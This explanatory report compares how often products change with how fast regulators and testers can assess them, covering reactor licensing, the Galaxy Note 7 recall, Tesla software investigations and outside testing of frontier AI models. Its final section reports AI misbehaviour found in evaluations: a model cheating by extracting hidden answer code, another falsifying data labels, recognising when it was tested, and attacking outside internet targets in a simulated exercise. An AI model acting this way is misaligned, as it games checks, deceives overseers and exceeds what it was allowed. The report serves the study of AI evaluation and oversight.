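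In September the NRC approved the Tennessee Valley Authority's plan for a small reactor, the BWRX-300, at Clinch River. The review took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The reactor is water-cooled and based partly on a larger design, and the NRC had already approved the site for small reactors in 2019.

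In November the NRC approved Long Mott, a plant with four X-energy Xe-100 reactors at a chemical works in Texas. Nieh said the agency had kept to its 18-month schedule. These counts start when the NRC formally begins its review. From application to approval, Clinch River took about 16 months and Long Mott just over 19, so Long Mott would narrowly miss the limit if applying counts as the first required step.

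Both permits also cover only construction, and each plant will need a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. The order's 18-month deadline applies to a decision to construct and operate a reactor, so neither case shows that the NRC can decide on both in that time.

The order doesn't explain all of the speed either. Both companies applied before Trump signed it, and the NRC finished most of the new rules too late to affect these reviews much. In World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), X-energy's chief executive credited the NRC's work and reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years. The faster reviews suggest that the NRC could have worked more quickly in the past, but they can't show whether it missed anything in them.

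### Critics and the missing operating record

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this and told Murphy that the NRC would take longer than 18 months if safety required it.

Others worry about the number of changes. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, and 71 guidance documents. They support more efficient regulation but doubt that the NRC has adequately studied the combined effect on safety. They also asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had removed.

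The lack of experience with new designs is a more basic difficulty. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has argued that unfamiliar types should be tested as prototypes before regulators license them for commercial use. Almost all of the 4,000 reactor-years behind the NRC's proposal come from water-cooled reactors. The Xe-100 uses helium to cool a bed of fuel pebbles, and the NRC had never approved such a core before. Germany and China have run only a few pebble-bed reactors. The last commercial gas-cooled reactor in the United States, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, closed in 1989 after years of water leaking into its cooling system.

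X-energy argues that its fuel makes a serious release of radioactive material unlikely. Each tiny fuel particle has a coating that holds it in even at very high temperatures, and government laboratories have tested such fuel for years. The company expects to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional reactor. If an accident can do less harm, it is reasonable to accept more uncertainty about how often one will happen. But the smaller zone depends on the fuel performing in a full-sized reactor as it did in tests, so operating experience is still needed.

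Dow, which owns the chemical works, hasn't yet decided whether to build Long Mott. If it goes ahead, it expects the plant to start up in the early 2030s. X-energy hopes to repeat its approach to licensing with other customers. If those customers start building before Long Mott has run for long, they may copy a fault that nobody has had a chance to find.

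## Smartphones: yearly models and the Galaxy Note 7 recall

Among older products, smartphones come closest to AI models in how often new versions arrive. Samsung released the Galaxy Note 5 in August 2015, the Note 7 in August 2016 (there was no Note 6) and the Note 8 in September 2017. The intervals were 364 and 392 days, about seven times OpenAI's median of 56 days.

Apple has also kept to a yearly schedule, though it is now spreading its launches out. In September 2026 it unveiled the iPhone 18 Pro and the iPhone Duo but no standard iPhone 18 (Christoffel, 2026, *No iPhone 18 announced today*). MacRumors' *Apple Skipping iPhone 18 This Year* (2026) said the standard model would probably arrive around March 2027. If that is right, Apple will launch phones about every six months, and the gap between standard models will grow from 12 months to about 18.

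### How a company releases a phone every year

Yearly phone models take much longer than a year to develop. An Apple vice president explained that the company starts planning an iPhone's camera about three years before release, when it fixes the specification of the phone's chip (MacRumors, *Apple Starts Planning a Future iPhone's Cameras Around Three Years in Advance*, 2021). By Little's Law, with three years of development and one release a year, about three generations are under way at any time. Above Avalon's *The Pixar iPhone* compares this to the film studio Pixar, which has several films in progress at once.

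Before mass production, engineers make several trial batches, called builds. Instrumental's *EVT, DVT, PVT Stage Gate Definitions*, a guide by an engineer who has worked on many such projects, gives typical sizes for consumer electronics:

| Build | Units made | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 10 or fewer | Find out whether the key ideas can work |
| Engineering validation | 100 to 1,000 | Choose a design and find its problems |
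| Design validation | 300 to 2,000 | Check that the factory can make the design with its final tools |
| Production validation | 1,000 to 20,000 | Check that it can do so at full speed |

Up to 40% of the units in the second build may fail. These failures are useful because engineers can still change the design. By the last build, the company intends to sell every unit that passes.

Under pressure to meet a fixed launch date, some managers try to merge the second and third builds, but in the guide author's experience this doesn't get the product out any sooner. The product also keeps changing after mass production begins. Suppliers adjust their processes, and quality tends to fall as engineers leave the factory for other work.

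### Tests before sale, and what they leave out

In the United States, a phone's radio needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission. Laboratories test whether the phone interferes with other equipment and measure how much radio energy the user's body absorbs.

Batteries go through a separate scheme run by CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. The big mobile networks require it, but the underlying safety standard is voluntary. According to Electronic Design's *Samsung tested batteries in house, Note 7 banned from U.S. commercial aircraft* (2016), the standard covers the battery's construction and packaging and the circuits that control charging. Laboratories test the battery alone, inside the phone and at high temperatures (SamMobile, 2016).

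These tests cover a short list of hazards that engineers already understand. They don't show whether the phone's software has security flaws, how years of use affect a teenager's sleep, or whether the factory will still make the same battery three months later.

They also reveal little about ageing. In July 2025, Google used a software update to reduce the battery capacity of older Pixel 6a phones, because the batteries could overheat after about 400 charges. The phone had gone on sale three years earlier, and Google had since released three successors in the same line. In September 2026, Japan's consumer agency disclosed a fire involving a Pixel 6a, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル「Pixel 6a」で発火事故、消費者庁が重大製品事故として公表* (2026).

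### Two recalls in six weeks

The best-known failure of phone testing, the Samsung Galaxy Note 7, came to light much faster. Samsung began selling the phone in ten markets on 19 August 2016. Five days later, a report of one exploding surfaced in South Korea, according to Fortune's *Here’s the Timeline of Samsung’s Galaxy Note 7 Recall Crisis* (2016). By 1 September, Samsung knew of 35 cases worldwide and had found what it called a "battery cell issue". On 2 September, it announced a global recall of 2.5 million phones.

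The formal US recall followed on 15 September and covered about a million phones. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016), lists 92 reports of overheating in the United States, with 26 reports of burns and 55 of property damage.

Samsung had bought batteries from two suppliers and blamed only one of them, so it gave customers replacement Note 7s with batteries from the other. It said that by 29 September more than a million people were using phones with the safe battery.

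Then the replacements began to catch fire. In early October, smoke from a Note 7 forced the evacuation of a Southwest Airlines plane in the United States. Two US networks stopped issuing the phone on 9 October, and Samsung ended production permanently on 11 October, 53 days after the launch. It expected to lose more than $5 billion in total (Toh, 2016, *Samsung Reportedly Self-Tested Its Galaxy Note 7 Batteries*).

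Two days later, a second recall covered all 1.9 million Note 7s sold in the US, including replacements. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) gives a total of 96 overheating reports, 23 of them new. That leaves 73 earlier reports instead of the original 92, so Samsung presumably discarded some after investigating them. Because report counts can be revised this way, the failure rates below are rough.

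### Two different defects

Samsung put 700 engineers on the investigation and hired three outside firms. The engineers tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, according to Samsung's *Our safety promise*. Samsung announced the results on 23 January 2017 (Samsung, 2017).

In a lithium-ion battery, a thin separator keeps the negative and positive electrodes apart. If they touch, the current between them produces heat, and a well-charged battery can get hot enough to burst into flames. Exponent, an engineering consultancy and one of the outside firms, found that this had happened in two unrelated ways (White, 2017, *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis*).

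In the first supplier's batteries, the outer pouch was too small for its contents and damaged a corner of the negative electrode. In the second supplier's batteries, poor welding left sharp lumps of metal on the positive electrode. As the battery swelled and shrank with normal charging, the lumps pressed towards the negative electrode, and some were tall enough to reach it. Some batteries also lacked a piece of protective tape.

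Exponent had checked the second supplier's batteries earlier and found nothing wrong. The welding defect appeared only in batteries made after that check. Samsung blamed the defect on the supplier's rush to produce enough batteries for the replacement phones. Exponent's first result was apparently correct for the batteries it examined, but it didn't apply to the ones customers were now receiving, even though the phone's name and generation hadn't changed.

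Some people also blamed haste for the original fault. VICE, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote that Samsung's executives had heard the next iPhone would be a minor update and pushed for new features and an earlier launch. The release dates only weakly support this, because 364 days is an ordinary yearly gap. But Samsung was attempting more in that time, including a battery with 17% more capacity than the Note 5's.

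### Why the trial builds missed the first defect

The 92 early reports in the United States came from about a million phones, or roughly 1 in 11,000. At that rate, a design validation build of 2,000 phones would have only about a 17% chance of producing at least one failure, even if engineers used the phones as much as customers did. A test of 200,000 phones, which Samsung ran only after the recalls, should produce about 18 failures.

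Although these failures were rare, Samsung and Exponent found the damage behind them in every battery they examined from the first supplier. An X-ray could have revealed this damage, and taking batteries apart could have revealed the second defect, according to *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation*. Samsung's checks before sale included neither, but it has since added both. A few X-rays could therefore have been more useful than testing thousands of phones, provided that someone recognised the damage as dangerous. Testers of AI models can rarely rely on this kind of inspection, because the cause of a rare failure is much harder to find inside a neural network.

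Samsung had certified the battery in its own laboratory. CTIA said that no other manufacturer did this, and that it had previously certified over 1,500 batteries without a problem. Self-testing creates a conflict of interest, but an outside laboratory running the same tests might also have missed the fault.

### Days to detection, months to an explanation

The table compares the main events with a yearly interval and OpenAI's median interval. The ratios in the first two rows are detection ratios, one counting the first report as the discovery and the other counting the recall.

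| Event | Days after launch | Divided by 365 days | Divided by 56 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of an explosion | 5 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Global recall | 14 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| End of production | 53 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Announcement of both causes | 157 | 0.43 | 2.80 |

Samsung found the fault quickly because so many people were using the phone. A million phones used for two weeks add up to about 38,000 years of use, which no company could match before a launch. Even if Samsung had released phones as often as OpenAI releases models, the recall would have come well before the next version.

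Finding the causes took 11 times as long as deciding on the recall. Because Samsung released its flagships yearly, it still announced the causes three months before the next one, the Galaxy S8, went on sale in April 2017. The Note 8 followed in September with a slightly smaller battery. If a new Note had come out every 56 days, two more would have been on sale before anyone could explain the fires. Engineers would have had to guess what to change, and Samsung's first guess, in September 2016, was only half right.

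The Consumer Product Safety Commission was slower still. In January 2017 it was continuing its own investigation, and its chairman warned people not to expect too much of it. He said Samsung had put more people on this one problem than the agency employed in total (Kaye, 2017, *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*). The agency doesn't approve phones before sale, so new models can go on sale before it has finished investigating older ones.

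### Why a yearly cycle has been tolerable

Phone companies have released new models every year for well over a decade without anything like drug trials or aircraft certification. Four conditions make this tolerable, and frontier AI models meet them only in part. How fully a model meets them depends largely on whether the developer hosts the model on its own computers or lets people download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

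A phone has few physical hazards, and they are easy to see. It can burn someone, give an electric shock or emit too much radio energy, and an owner whose phone is smoking will know that something is wrong. A frontier model, whether hosted or downloadable, can do harm in many ways, some of which the user may never notice.

When a phone fails, the damage is usually local. The US notices on the Note 7 list burns and property damage but no deaths. The main exception is a fire on an aircraft, which is why the FAA advised passengers on 8 September not to turn on or charge the phone during flights. Security flaws are another exception, since an attacker can exploit the same flaw in millions of phones. Harm from a frontier model can spread just as widely. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse and block accounts, but nobody can do this for a model that people run on their own computers.

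Manufacturers can also trace phones and get them back. Each phone has a unique number, which Note 7 owners could enter on a website to check whether the recall covered theirs. Kaye put the US response at 97% and contrasted it with the dangerously low rates in many other recalls. Unlike a toaster maker, Samsung could also send out software updates that stopped the remaining phones from charging. Even so, by late January it had recovered just over 96% of the 3 million phones it had sold, leaving up to 120,000 missing. An AI developer can withdraw a hosted model more completely, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

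Finally, each new phone poses much the same risks as the last one. Engineers could use what they learned from the Note 7 because later phones also had lithium-ion batteries, with the same kinds of electrodes and separators. But familiar risks can make people complacent. The industry wrote its battery standard in 2006 and hadn't revised it since 2011, according to IndustryWeek's *Samsung Note 7 Battery Fires Reveal Flawed Safeguards, US Says*, although customers kept demanding smaller batteries that charged faster and lasted longer. With frontier models, the risks don't stay the same, whether or not people can download the weights, because a more capable model may be able to do dangerous things that its predecessor couldn't.

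## Cars updated by software: investigations of a product that keeps changing

Carmakers traditionally replaced a model every five to seven years, with a smaller facelift about halfway through. A customer's car stayed as the factory had built it unless a workshop changed it. Over-the-air updates, which a car downloads over the internet, now let carmakers change it without a workshop visit. Tesla, the US electric carmaker, regularly uses them to change how its cars steer, brake and warn their drivers.

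The development cycle for new cars has also become shorter. Some Chinese makers now develop a new car in about two years or less, roughly half the time established companies usually take. They reuse parts across models, replace some physical tests with simulations and overlap stages that other companies do in sequence. Software updates make this easier because companies can release software after launch if it isn't ready in time.

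Because car software is updated often, an investigator may spend two years studying crashes and then find that few of the cars still run the version involved.

### The Autopilot investigation

No US agency approves a car's design before sale. Makers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects. It starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if its concerns remain. If there is a safety defect, the maker has to recall the cars and repair them for free.

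NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot on 13 August 2021, according to Teslarati, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets out what the investigators found. They reviewed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023 and set aside 489, for example because the data were too thin or the other driver was at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

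- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to deal with.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

Thirteen of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot inspired confidence by doing much of the driving but did too little to ensure drivers paid attention.

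On 12 December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began, Tesla recalled about two million cars. The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings and controls. OpenAI would release 15 models in 28 months at its median interval.

Many updates had gone out by then, but crashes under old software were still good evidence about the new software because the weakness lay in a design choice that the versions shared. NHTSA had seen the same pattern in every Tesla model and hardware version, and the recall covered cars with any version of Autopilot. Those crashes could not show whether the remedy would work.

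### Checking the remedy

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the remedy worked only if the owner switched it on, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same concerns.

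When NHTSA ran its own tests of the remedy with the driver-facing camera covered, it could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

The test is stronger evidence than the crashes because it compares the two versions directly, though on a narrower question. Twenty crashes show that the update didn't prevent every accident of this type, but they can't show whether it made such accidents rarer. To learn that, investigators would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update.

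Outsiders can't easily check Tesla's side of the argument because its first response to the agency's questions was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets and junctions, though the driver must still supervise it. NHTSA began investigating it on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras alone, and a separate part of the software is supposed to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver.

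By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine FSD crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. Gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes.

Tesla started work on an improved warning system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Almost 21 months after work began, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

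On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million when the case opened. The agency's concerns included both the warning system Tesla first released and the updated version.

The agency's next questions show how much work a changing product adds for investigators. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, asked which version of FSD each car was running when it crashed. It asked Tesla to describe every relevant change, with the reduction in crashes the company had expected and the reduction it had seen. It also asked about changes planned for the next 120 days, so its questions covered software that customers didn't have yet.

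A 2024 update weakened the "FSD Degraded" alert by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. In one of its questions, NHTSA asked what studies the decision was based on.

The answers were due on 12 August. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the questions, including those about the crashes and the software changes, and the agency agreed, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The new deadline was 23 September, 23 months after the investigation began.

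### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation of FSD, this time into cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured.

Several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. Tesla then did something to fix the problem there. That probably made the junction safer, but it also made the site less useful for testing. If Tesla corrected only how its cars handle that junction, their good behaviour there is weak evidence that they will behave well at others.

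In its December *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for the versions of both FSD and the map data at each incident, since either could have affected what the car did. Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026, but after several extensions the last of them was due on 17 April, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). On 4 March, NHTSA recorded that it had also agreed to limit the answers about tests and software changes to the versions called FSD (Supervised). This made the work manageable but left out the earlier Beta versions.

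In August 2026 a driver reported that a Tesla had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly hit a train. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the car was running FSD 14.3.7, then the latest version. The second investigation covers railway crossings. One driver's account can't show how common the fault is, but it is a reason not to assume that newer versions have fixed it.

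### How many versions came out in the meantime

Tesla doesn't publish separate version numbers for Autopilot, so the table uses those of FSD for all three cases.

| Investigation | Opened | Stage reached | Months to that stage | New whole-number versions of FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | August 2021 | Closed April 2024 | 32 | 10, 11 and 12 |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Engineering analysis, answers due September 2026 | 23 | 13 and 14 |
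| FSD and traffic laws | October 2025 | Preliminary evaluation, answers due April 2026 | 6 | 14, released the same week |

The Autopilot investigation began 28 months before the recall. If a car generation lasts six years, the assessment ratio is about 0.4. But FSD got a new whole-number version about every ten months in that period, and measured against those versions, the ratio is nearly 3. Whole-number versions also leave out most updates. For example, FSD went from 14.1 to 14.3.7 between October 2025 and August 2026.

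Rare faults are hard to track from one version to the next. Suppose an old version had one crash in fog per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would need about 300 million miles without such a crash before investigators could be reasonably confident that it was any better. If Tesla replaced it after 100 million miles, investigators couldn't tell whether it was better, even if it had never crashed in fog. They could combine the miles of several versions, but only by assuming that the versions handle fog in the same way, which is what they are trying to find out.

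Crashes in cars running old software versions can show that a hazard exists and sometimes, as with Autopilot, that its cause is common to all versions. To find out whether an update removed the hazard, an agency needs tests of the new version or data from a large amount of driving with it.

### Approving the maker's update process

Many countries outside the United States, including those of the EU, require a government authority to approve a type of car before makers can sell it. Frequent updates would undermine this approval if makers could change an approved car at will. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, addresses this mainly by regulating how makers manage updates.

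The maker needs a software update management system, a set of procedures for deciding which cars should get an update, checking that it is compatible with them, keeping records and informing owners. The authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must check whether it affects any characteristic that the authority approved, such as braking performance. If it does, the maker needs a new or extended approval before releasing it, but other updates can go out without the authority's permission.

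A new music app therefore goes straight to customers, while a change to the brakes may have to wait. The authority's workload depends on the number of makers and important changes rather than the total number of updates. Assessing AI developers instead of single models is attractive partly for the same reason.

The regulation's weak point is that it relies on the maker to judge what an update affects. Boeing made similar judgements about MCAS and got them wrong. An audit can check that a company has a sensible procedure, but not that the company reaches the right answer every time. The regulation also controls changes, so it does less about a weakness that was in the approved design from the start, as Autopilot's was.

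### China's limits on updates

China has gone further and tried to reduce the number of updates. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file updates with the authorities before releasing them. If an update changes a car's approved technical characteristics, the carmaker must first get the approval changed. Carmakers also may not use an update to hide a defect that calls for a recall.

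On 29 March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway seconds after its driver-assistance system had handed control back to the driver. In April, China's industry ministry met carmakers and told them to update less often and to stop testing unfinished driver-assistance software on their customers. In September, Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s to fix weaknesses in their driver assistance with a software update.

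A mandatory national standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires makers to have a management system much like the one in the UN regulation. The ministry has also drafted a safety standard for driver-assistance systems, which is planned to take effect in 2027.

Fewer updates give investigators more driving data about each version, but repairs may also arrive later unless regulators let urgent fixes through quickly.

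### The case for fast updates

Carmakers reply that updates repair cars much faster than workshops can, and the Autopilot recall supports them. Tesla had updated 1.82 million of the 2.03 million cars, or 90%, by the first quarterly report after the recall, and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows that another Tesla recall, for software that might not detect an unlatched bonnet, had reached 99.3% of the cars by mid-2026. Workshop recalls often leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired, because owners have to take them in.

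Updates can also let a maker improve a product during an investigation. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into a feature that lets owners move their Tesla with a phone app. Field (2026) writes in *NHTSA Closes Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature* that the reported crashes had caused only minor damage and no injuries. By then, Tesla had sent out six updates to help the cars detect obstacles such as moving gates, according to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

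Over-the-air updates can spread a new fault just as quickly. In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of FSD Beta to more than 11,000 cars, and some of them began to brake for obstacles that weren't there. Drivers noticed within a day, and Tesla released a corrected version the day after that. A workshop recall would almost certainly have taken longer, but without over-the-air updates the fault wouldn't have reached so many cars overnight.

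That fault was easy to notice and check, but repairs for rarer failures take longer to judge, even when they arrive quickly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, finished a software fix in November 2025 after its cars had broken the rules for stopped school buses. According to CBT News, NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix.

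## Testing frontier models: how many days evaluators get

US investigators examine a car's software mainly after drivers have started using it. The leading AI companies let a few outside organisations test a new model before release, but now usually for days or weeks rather than months. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

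How much testers can learn in three days depends on how much of the work computers can do for them.

### What an outside evaluation involves

Testers do much of their work before running any tests. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, its testers first work out how a model might contribute to harm, for example by helping an inexperienced criminal attack a power company's computers, and which abilities it would need to do so. They then choose or write tests of those abilities and find out how people and earlier models score on them, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing that specialists get, say, 40%.

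Once testers have access to the model, they try to bring out its best performance with different prompts, software tools or extra training. This step, called elicitation, matters because too little effort here can make a capable model look harmless. They then run the tests and score the answers, by computer or by hand. Specialists may also question the model at length, and some studies compare people who use it with people who have only a search engine. Finally, the testers check their results and write a report, which the developer may review before publication.

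The institute plans to start with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, it adds manual work that can take one to two weeks. For a large jump in ability, it may bring in full teams of experts or study human users, which can take several weeks. Testers with only a week of access may therefore find the first warning sign just as their access ends.

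More computers speed up the automated part of testing. In its three days with Astra, Apollo ran a single test scenario at least 30,000 times. But people still have to devise new tests, read suspicious transcripts and recruit human volunteers.

Some individual tests also take a long time now. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a web browser, it first succeeded after 29 hours, but that version of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Testers can run many such attempts at once, but if they need the result of one before they can design the next, they can finish only one or two in three days.

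METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

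The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these numbers reliable. Running the same tests more times wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

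### Access periods since GPT-4

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected access periods from system cards and evaluators' reports, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its work. The rows below up to GPT-5.5 come from that collection. The later ones come from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

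| Model | First release | Outside tester | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Undisclosed, but recruitment began in August 2022 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Various groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months, judging by the dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
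| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
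| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated in METR's report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Some of these figures are days of access and others are days of work. A tester who receives a model a week before launch may have less than a week to deliver results. Testers of the same model can also get different amounts of time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week with Opus 4.6, while the UK institute had three working days.

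Companies often don't disclose how long evaluators get for testing. Astra's system card doesn't list how long SecureBio, the UK institute or the security company Irregular tested the model. The published periods may not be typical.

The time evaluators get with new models has not fallen steadily. The longest periods were for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but those entries cover broad campaigns with many experts, some of whom may have had the model only briefly. METR's access grew from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to up to three weeks for o3 and GPT-5. It had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and two weeks with Mythos 5.1 ten months later.

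The UK institute's access to Anthropic's models looks worse. It had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and it got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had let similar US organisations test the model and hadn't explained why it left the UK institute out for the first time. UK officials saw the decision as part of a wider protectionist shift. The decision may have had nothing to do with a tight schedule.

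### The 2025 report of shortened testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the testing described it as less thorough and short of resources. They said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI.

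One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. If that is right, almost every period in the table would have been too short to find them. Two months is also about OpenAI's median interval between releases, so a discovery that late could come just as the next model appeared. But this is one person's account of a time when testers were still inventing their methods. Today's testers would probably find the same abilities sooner because they have ready-made tests for many dangerous abilities, though these tests don't help with abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

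The table also suggests that not every tester had just "days", since METR had at least 15 days with o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Other testers may well have had less time.

OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by giving models extra training in dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and then testing them. The newspaper also reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI did use the method later in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

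The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied, according to The Decoder, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Even if they were, a small late change can matter a great deal, as Boeing found when it gave MCAS more power and didn't consistently update its safety assessments. Testing checkpoints is safer if testers repeat at least their most important tests on the final version. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

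### What testers could not conclude

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research. It had given Apollo one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. According to the passage of the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop.

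Declining was probably more useful than publishing a rushed result, because readers could have mistaken "we found nothing" for good news.

Apollo published results for Astra, along with a warning about them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt described the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on its falsification rate in those conditions is about 1 in 6,700.

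Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Another 20,000 runs of the same scenario would have added very little. A more convincing scenario might have helped, but people need time to design one.

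The UK institute built a new test for Astra, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. It gave the model a hard security exercise in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But the institute couldn't complete its tests of how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools. It said limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. When OpenAI published the card, the institute was still running experiments to find out whether Astra had attacked only because it suspected a simulation.

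For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and added a small number of its own tests. It concluded that the model was probably more capable than any public one but couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This approach saves time because METR doesn't repeat the developer's work, but its conclusion depends on what the developer chooses to share.

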